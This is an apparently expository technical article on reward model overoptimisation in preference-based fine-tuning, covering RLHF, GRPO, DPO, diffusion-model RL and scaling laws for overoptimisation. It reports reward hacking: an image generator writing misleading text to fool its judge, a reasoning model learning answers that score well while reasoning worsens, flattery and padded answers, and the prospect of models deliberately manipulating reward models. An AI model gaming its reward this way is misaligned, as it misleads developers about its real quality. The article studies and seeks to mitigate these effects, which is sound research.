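# Reward model overoptimisation and trust weighting in preference-based fine-tuning of text, image and video models

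## What is being optimised when a generative model is fine-tuned on preferences?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a generative model of text, images or video so that its outputs come closer to what people like. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate a very large collection of text or pictures. That collection includes poor work as well as good, so imitation alone does not teach the model to favour the good. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or an attractive picture, but most people can say which of two they prefer. Developers therefore collect comparisons, train a second network to predict them, and adjust the generative model until its outputs score well under that network. In language modelling, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

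The second network is the reward model. The generative model being fine-tuned is the policy, which gives a probability distribution over outputs $y$ for each prompt $x$. Fine-tuning therefore maximises a prediction of human choices, which is learned from a limited sample of those choices and has errors. How much harm the errors do depends on the method used to update the policy from the scores.

### From comparisons to a score

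An annotator sees a prompt and two outputs and picks one. The usual way to turn many such picks into a score is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every output a number $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of a preference depend on the gap between two numbers:

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

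When two outputs have equal rewards, annotators are equally likely to choose either one. A lead of one point gives the higher-reward output a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points gives it an 88% chance. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its weights to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the output the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. For text, the reward model often starts as a copy of the language model, with one added layer that produces a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

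The formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so the data cannot determine their absolute values. Adding ten points to every output for one prompt changes no predicted choice. Where annotators only compare outputs for the same prompt, a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another is therefore no evidence that the first prompt got the better answer. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this doesn't matter for a single reward model, since two rewards that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt lead to the same optimal policy. It does matter when comparing reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to shift each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero before they could compare them. Anyone who treats the spread of several reward models' scores as a sign of uncertainty needs to make the same adjustment.

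Annotators also call ties, which the basic model doesn't allow. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, found that a plain Bradley–Terry reward model often gave quite different rewards to two videos that annotators had judged equal. They switched to an extension that adds a tie as a third outcome and a parameter for how readily people call one. At the value they chose, two videos with equal rewards have a two-in-three chance of a tie. After training, the reward gaps for tied pairs clustered near zero.

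### The objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, the natural move would be to find the policy with the highest average score. Practitioners add a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the policy before this stage, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own outputs, measured in nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Liu and colleagues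 state the same objective for video.

The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The optimal policy is the reference distribution, reweighted. Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and B scores two points higher. With $\beta = 1$, B's share rises to about 45%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to about 86%.

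The exponential amplifies reward errors. If the reward model overrates one output by half a point and $\beta$ is 0.1, the error multiplies that output's odds against any correctly scored output by $e^{5}$, or nearly 150, at the optimum. A policy trained hard against a slightly wrong reward therefore produces overrated outputs far more often than the size of the error would suggest.

### Ways of raising the score

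The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system draws $n$ outputs for a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Its distance from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which Gao and colleagues used to calculate a distance of about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Because this distance grows only logarithmically with $n$, best-of-n optimises mildly, and moving further from the original policy soon takes a very large number of samples.

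Policy-gradient methods build the preference into the weights. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an update makes outputs that score above a baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. The difference between an output's score and the baseline is its advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm in RLHF, gets its baseline from a critic, another network that learns to predict future reward. PPO also limits each update by using the ratio $\rho$ of an output's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. An output with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, and one with a negative advantage stops once $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. This clipping discourages the policy from moving far from its previous version in one update, whereas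 the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the reference model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ outputs, and the group supplies the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In GRPO, four outputs for the same prompt with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and get advantages of about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update then uses PPO's clipping and usually a KL term in the loss. Subtracting the mean removes exactly the per-prompt constant that Bradley–Terry leaves undetermined, but dividing by the standard deviation has side effects when trust weights are used. Omitting the critic saves considerable memory and computation, because the critic is typically as large as the policy,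 as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. However, GRPO requires more sampling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that practitioners often use far more outputs per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, since an output's advantage comes entirely from comparison with the other outputs for that prompt.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimum around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

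$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is intractable, but it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly on the annotated pairs:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

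Each training step raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. Training doesn't require generating new samples or scoring them.

DPO can also overoptimise a proxy, the implicit reward in its policy, which is fitted to the same finite set of comparisons as a separate reward model would be. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of true preference and found that DPO and similar methods overoptimise along a curve of the same form as the one Gao and colleagues fitted to ordinary RLHF.

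### Denoising as a sequence of actions

PPO, GRPO and DPO all need the probability of an output. This is easy to compute for a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. Training an image diffusion model, by contrast, means adding random noise to real images in small steps and teaching a network to undo each step. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and applies the network repeatedly until it reaches a clean image $x_0$. There is no tractable formula for the probability of $x_0$.

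Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by treating the steps as decisions, in a method they named denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The policy is the distribution from which the sampler draws that next image, a Gaussian centred on the network's prediction, and its probabilities have an exact formula. The reward arrives once, when the picture is finished. Their basic update sums over all the steps, 50 in their experiments:

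$$\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c),$$

with $c$ for the prompt. Every step gets the same credit for the final score. Liu, He and Li (2026), in the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, point out how crude this is, since the early steps settle the layout and the late ones only refine details.

Most recent image and video generators use flow matching, a method related to diffusion. Training mixes a real image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to give $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and the network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which points from the image to the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and follows the velocity backwards by solving a differential equation. This is efficient, but the starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the steps have no usable probabilities and reinforcement learning has little variety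 in the samples it learns from.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) restored the randomness by replacing the deterministic equation with a stochastic one. The new equation adds fresh noise at each step and corrects the drift so that the distribution of images at every step matches the original. Each step is again Gaussian, so GRPO applies, and the KL divergence from the reference model reduces to a scaled squared distance between the two models' velocity predictions. The amount of noise needs tuning, because too little slowed learning and too much degraded the images until the reward fell to zero. Training could also use rough images made in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made it more than four times faster.

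DPO also has a visual version. Flow-DPO, from the video paper by Liu and colleagues, replaces the log-probabilities with prediction errors. It trains the network to reduce its velocity error, relative to the reference model's, more on the preferred video than on the rejected one.

The objective is almost the same for images as for text, except that the step probabilities come from the sampler and the reward model scores pixels.

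### Reward models for images and video

Many image reward models build on CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in a shared space where matching pairs lie close together. PickScore is a CLIP encoder tuned on a large set of human choices between images made from the same prompt, and its single score combines visual quality with fit to the prompt. ImageReward and the Human Preference Score (HPS, mostly used in its second version, HPSv2) also learn from human preferences over generated images. The LAION aesthetics predictor is a linear model on CLIP's features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings, and it ignores the prompt. Newer reward models such as UnifiedReward start from vision-language models, which take in images and text together.

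For video, the VideoAlign project of Liu and colleagues produced a reward model named VideoReward. The team generated videos from 16,000 prompts with 12 text-to-video systems and paired them into 182,000 comparisons. Hired annotators judged each pair separately on visual quality, motion quality and match with the text. VideoReward gives a score for each of these criteria. It is designed so that the two quality scores depend only on the video, because earlier designs could give the same video a different visual quality score under a different prompt.

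These scores have unrelated scales, so a one-point gain means something quite different on each. On one set of test prompts, the untuned image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 22.34 on PickScore and 0.87 on ImageReward. Experiments also use the scores in different roles. Liu and colleagues trained against PickScore in *Flow-GRPO* and kept ImageReward and UnifiedReward as held-out checks, while Black and colleagues trained against ImageReward in one comparison. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a study of overoptimisation in flow models, combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward into a gold score. None of these scores is a human judgement, and reward models trained on similar data may well share errors.

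### Overoptimisation, and two kinds of uncertainty

Gao and colleagues use "overoptimisation" to mean optimising so much against a learned model that it hinders the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, though it also describes performance that merely levels off. The behaviour behind overoptimisation is reward hacking, in which the generative model produces outputs that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

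*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a case of reward model overoptimisation in text. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model with a reward model for helpfulness, and the reasoning model learned to write answers that scored well while its performance on complex reasoning got worse. More familiar symptoms in text are flattery of the user and unnecessarily long answers.

The best-known image case comes from Black and colleagues, who fine-tuned a generator to draw the right number of animals. A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The generator learned to add text that misled LLaVA. When prompted for six turtles, it drew eight, with "sixx ttutttas" written above them. In another run, the same team rewarded images for being hard to compress, and the pictures eventually dissolved into noise. LLaVA was wrong about the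 turtles, and a second model might have disagreed with it. But an estimate of the reward's uncertainty would not have revealed the compression problem, because file size was measured perfectly and was the wrong objective.

One of two reasons to doubt a reward model is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little relevant data. For example, earlier video preference datasets held short, low-resolution clips from older generators. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on these clips may miss fine detail and long-range motion in modern footage, while penalising glitches that newer systems no longer produce. Comparisons of newer videos reduce this uncertainty, so the team collected them.

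Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the preferences themselves. Annotators often disagree about the same pair of videos, a problem that Liu and colleagues describe in their survey as common in video preference data. If 55% of people prefer the first clip, collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of that percentage but doesn't reduce the disagreement.

A standard reward model does not distinguish disagreement among people from gaps in what it has learned. The difference between its scores for two outputs implies a probability that one is preferred, and a value near one half may mean that people are split or that the model has not learned which they prefer. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) states that reward models with a single Bradley–Terry score provide no uncertainty estimate. For overoptimisation, epistemic uncertainty, which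 comes from what the model has not learned, seems more urgent because fine-tuning moves the policy towards outputs unlike those the annotators saw. Lowering an output's score because people disagree about it is closer to choosing whose taste should count.

### Where distrust can enter

A developer who doubts the reward model's scores can intervene at four points in this process. The first is before any optimisation, when the developer can replace the reward $r(x,y)$ with a lower number wherever the reward model seems unsure. Hahami and colleagues call this pessimism. In its common form, several reward models score each output, and its reward is lowered when they disagree.

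A developer can also leave the scores unchanged and adjust the update, either by shrinking the advantage of samples, prompts or reward components that seem unreliable or by changing the clipping. Under GRPO, this has a different effect from discounting the reward. In the group with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6, suppose the 6 is suspect. Cutting it to 4 lowers the group's mean, so the third output's advantage rises from zero to about 0.45. Halving the suspect output's advantage leaves the other three advantages unchanged.

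Developers who distrust the reward model can also constrain the policy more tightly, with a larger $\beta$, a fixed limit on the KL divergence or an earlier end to training. Aouad and colleagues argue that the permitted divergence should grow with the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. GARDO, a method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, varies the constraint by sample, adding a penalty only where the reward model is uncertain.

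The remaining option is to improve the reward model, with newer comparisons, better handling of ties and noisy labels, or a different architecture. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) replaces the standard architecture with a probabilistic model. According to the paper, the standard design produces a single overconfident score and relies on features that just happen to accompany good answers.

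## How does true quality change as a learned reward is optimised harder?

Human judgements are an expensive way to measure how true quality changes as a learned reward is optimised harder. Researchers would need to collect new judgements at many stages of optimisation, for many reward models, and neighbouring stages often differ so little in quality that each measurement takes many labels.

### Replacing the annotators with a model

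Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by using a large reward model instead. This gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which fine-tuned GPT-3 on human feedback. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

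The plots show both scores against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The initial policy scores zero, and one unit of gold score is one standard deviation.

Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly, levels off and then falls as the proxy chooses from more samples, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Results for single questions are more erratic. For one question in the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten samples, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge.

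Gao and colleagues point out that the experiment captures only the harm from learning the labels imperfectly, not any gap between the labels and what people actually want, and that results with one reward model judging another might not carry over to people. Other researchers have since used the same design to test reward ensembles. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n up to $n = 405$, or about 5 nats. Of the three proxies it compared, the plain Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen answers the highest proxy scores, but those answers had the lowest gold scores.

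### Two fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that a two-parameter formula fits the gold score for each method of optimisation:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first formula is for best-of-n and the second is for reinforcement learning. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and between reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

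For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's location, $\alpha/2\beta$, as the maximum score.) The gain falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$. It returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

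With made-up coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which is 4 nats. Since $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$, reaching that peak takes about 147 samples per prompt. The gain falls back to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. The best of six samples is just under 1 nat from the original policy and already delivers about three quarters of the peak gain.

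The exponential makes the peak much harder to forecast for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. If the estimated $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, the forecast peak for reinforcement learning is at a KL of about 55 nats. If the true $\beta$ is 10% lower than estimated, the peak is at about 106 nats. The same error for best-of-n puts the peak's KL only 23% above the forecast.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still predicted the gold score well when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails close to the starting policy. The team tried two variants with a finite slope, but one extrapolated worse and the other needed an extra parameter. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

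A nat of KL divergence represents different amounts of optimisation in reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both while the gold score was rising and while it was falling. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, whereas each PPO update starts from the previous one, so KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing the proxy or gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

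There is a mathematical reason for the square root. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study what happens when a policy shifts slightly towards outputs with high proxy scores, along the exponential reweighting that solves the KL-penalised objective. A small shift of size $s$ raises average quality in proportion to $s$, but it raises the KL divergence in proportion to $s^2$. In the notation used here, the gain is therefore

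$$R(d) \approx A d + B d^2, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and true quality and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality. This is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula with $\alpha = A$ and $\beta = -B$. The coefficient $B$ depends on the quality of outputs whose proxy scores lie far from the average, with a correction for skewed scores. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore have different curves.

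Choi and colleagues estimated $A$ and $B$ from items that several people had rated, mainly summaries, translations and stories, and used them to predict the gain on other items. These predictions were more accurate than those from $A$ alone, but they were tested only up to 0.1 nats. Choi and colleagues also warn that a negative $B$ means the gain is starting to saturate, not that it will later reverse. So the curve starts with this shape for almost any proxy, but $A$ and $B$ don't predict the fall several nats later, which Gao and colleagues found by experiment.

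### What moves the peak

Larger reward models can be optimised further before true quality starts to fall. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n runs, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's size, and $\beta$ fell as the model grew. For reinforcement learning, they could hold $\alpha$ constant across all sizes and let only $\beta$ vary. By the formula above, a smaller $\beta$ makes the peak higher and moves it further out.

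More comparisons also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. Validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, against 0.693 for guessing. It was 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. The coefficients did not follow a clean trend with the amount of data, so the experiment did not establish how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support.

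Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy began with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about models thousands of times more capable. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may no longer hold once a model can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

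They also offer an interpretation of the two coefficients. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then picking outputs by proxy score partly selects for lucky noise. The expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

With equal variances, two points of proxy score bring only one point of gold score, but the policy never gets worse. Gao and colleagues connect this effect with $\alpha$. They attribute the downturn in gold score, and so most of $\beta$, to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

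Collecting new comparisons from the current policy should reduce this second effect. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested such rounds, pooling all the comparisons and restarting the policy from its original weights each time. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but by less in later rounds.

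### The same hump without a reward model

DPO and its relatives overoptimise too, although they train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* covers DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. The team trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings of $\beta$ for each. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL constraint, not the coefficient in the curves above. They measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

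For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with looser constraints often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimisation almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly matters, but it matters in these methods because the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy is a larger reward model too.

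The reinforcement learning formula, with win rate as $R$, had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, did about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that win rate rises and then falls than that the curve has a logarithmic term.

The likely cause is that the comparisons do not determine a unique policy. The paper gives a minimal example with three possible answers, where the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely, so a policy can minimise it either by splitting its probability between them or by putting all of it on the third answer, which no annotator saw. In a small simulated environment with a single preference, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences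 absent from the data.

Overoptimisation was not visible in standard training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward on comparisons had little or no correlation with the policy's win rate. For IPO the correlation was weak, and it arose entirely because larger models were better on both measures.

### How much divergence can a set of comparisons support?

Aouad and colleagues addressed the question about data that Gao and colleagues had left open. Their model, published in September 2026, treats fine-tuning as a selection problem. Each response in a large pool has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability $p$. Before any prompt arrives, annotators compare $M$ pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their rewards.

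A base policy picks an admissible response knowing nothing about rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. An informed policy also sees the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the base policy may not exceed $K$. The quantity $p$ stands for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The gain $\Delta$ of any informed policy over the base policy then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

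The proof bounds the gain twice, once using only the divergence budget and once using only the data.

For the budget, take any positive number $t$. A general inequality says that an average under the new policy can exceed what the base policy makes likely only by paying for it in KL:

$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \;\le\; K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

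The last step holds because rewards under the base policy are normally distributed. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is also the initial slope in Choi and colleagues' formula when the proxy correlates perfectly with true quality.

For the data, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those earns $\mu$ on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected value of $Z$, the largest value of $R_i - \mu$ among responses that are both compared and admissible, or zero if none is above average. There are at most $2pM$ such responses on average. Replacing the maximum by a sum and taking logarithms gives

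$$t\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \;\le\; \log(1+2pM) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Choosing the best $t$, as before, gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Both limits hold, so the smaller one applies. The argument holds regardless of how the reward model is trained or whether the labels are noisy.

The bound is also nearly achievable. Annotators could compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which gives a full ranking if the labels are exact. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the admissible ranked responses at random and returns the highest-ranked, which is best-of-n within a budget of $K$ nats. The largest of $n$ standard normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ until the ranked responses run out. When the budget and the data are both large, this method comes within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound.

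Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow like $\log(pM)$, which is very slow. The table gives the two sides of the data limit at three scales, with a doubling at each.

| Relevant comparisons, $pM$ | Divergence the data can support (nats) | Highest possible gain (in units of $\sigma$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.30 | 3.26 |
| 200 | 5.99 | 3.46 |
| 1,000 | 7.60 | 3.90 |
| 2,000 | 8.29 | 4.07 |
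| 100,000 | 12.21 | 4.94 |
| 200,000 | 12.90 | 5.08 |

Each doubling adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, whatever the starting point, but the gain from doubling shrinks from 0.21 standard deviations at the top of the table to 0.14 at the bottom. With Aouad and colleagues' comparison scheme, a doubling supports only about 0.35 more nats. Developers can't use these figures to set a budget, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset.

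### Testing the comparison law

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction by repeating the gold-reward experiment with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3 supplied the labels, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public set of chatbot conversations and formed 300 pairs of answers for each, giving 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these. They then found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt.

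For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. The pattern held when the team replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting of the sampled answers. It also held when they added enough label noise to flip a third of the preferences, although the fits with noise explained less of the variation, roughly 95% to 96%.

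The experiment gives good evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic or slower, but weaker evidence that they follow $\sqrt{\log M}$ specifically. A line in $\log M$ accounted for 99.0% in the same test, which is statistically indistinguishable from the square-root result, and it did very slightly better with noisy labels. The two forms are hard to tell apart because they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range of the data. The tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

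The design limits what a developer can conclude in three ways. The fits concern the peak's height, not its location, so they don't directly test the advice to increase the budget by a fixed amount per doubling. The team increased $M$ by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the result may not hold for a developer who adds comparisons on the same prompts. The exponential reweighting also chooses among existing samples without training a policy. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences as future work. The assumption of normal rewards turned out to matter less. The gold scores were skewed towards low values on four prompts that the team examined, but the trend across prompts still held.

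### Flattening or falling?

Gao and colleagues' curves fall after the peak, whereas Aouad and colleagues' bound is flat once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$. More divergence cannot help beyond that point, but an upper bound can't show that more divergence lowers true quality.

The gold score cannot fall in the construction behind the lower bound, because the proxy there is the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. A policy's average proxy score equals its average gold score, so a larger budget either raises both or leaves both unchanged. A shortage of data therefore explains a plateau, but a decline requires a proxy that is worse than the best one the data allow. Such a proxy gives high scores to outputs it has learned little about, when it should score them as average.

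Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a precise condition for the fall when answers are simply right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the proxy's scores for right answers are normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those for wrong answers with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. With few samples, the means decide, so accuracy rises if $\mu_c > \mu_w$. With many, the spread decides. If $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, the top wrong answer eventually overtakes the top right one, at about $n^\star$ samples, where

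$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

Beyond that point, accuracy falls towards zero. If right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and the spreads of the two groups' scores differ by 0.5, the turning point comes at about 7 samples. It comes at about 260 samples for a difference of 0.3, and about 270,000 for 0.2. A modest change in the reward model can therefore determine whether users ever reach the turning point.

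Gao and colleagues' calculation never produces a decline because its independent noise has the same spread for good and bad outputs. Real reward models often violate that condition. Yano and colleagues used six leading reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of thousands of mathematics and programming tasks. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had the larger variance. In some settings best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell, while in others it kept improving or levelled off. A heavy tail of proxy scores doesn't by itself cause a decline, since the answers in the tail may be right. They also built a stopping rule that estimates $n^\star$ from the scores alone. With the reward model most prone to this decline, the rule prevented much of the loss on datasets where accuracy fell, but brought no gain on the others. Their analysis covers only tasks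 with checkable answers.

Other papers construct examples in which the true reward declines. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the proxy equals the true reward except above a cutoff, where better answers get lower scores. The paper introduces HedgeTune, which finds the $n$ at which true reward peaks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an exact example with a handful of outputs. When the proxy overrated rare, poor outputs, stronger optimisation raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40. When the largest error was on an output that was already common, even a tightly restricted form of optimisation could exploit it, and the true reward fell to about 0.04 while the proxy reward reached 0.87. The peak's position therefore depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges as well as on how large the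 errors are, and an error on an output that the starting policy often produces can do harm after very little divergence.

### Are there such curves for images or video?

Gao and colleagues fitted true quality against KL divergence for text models, but no published study appears to have done the same for an image or video generator. The closest studies each show only part of the pattern.

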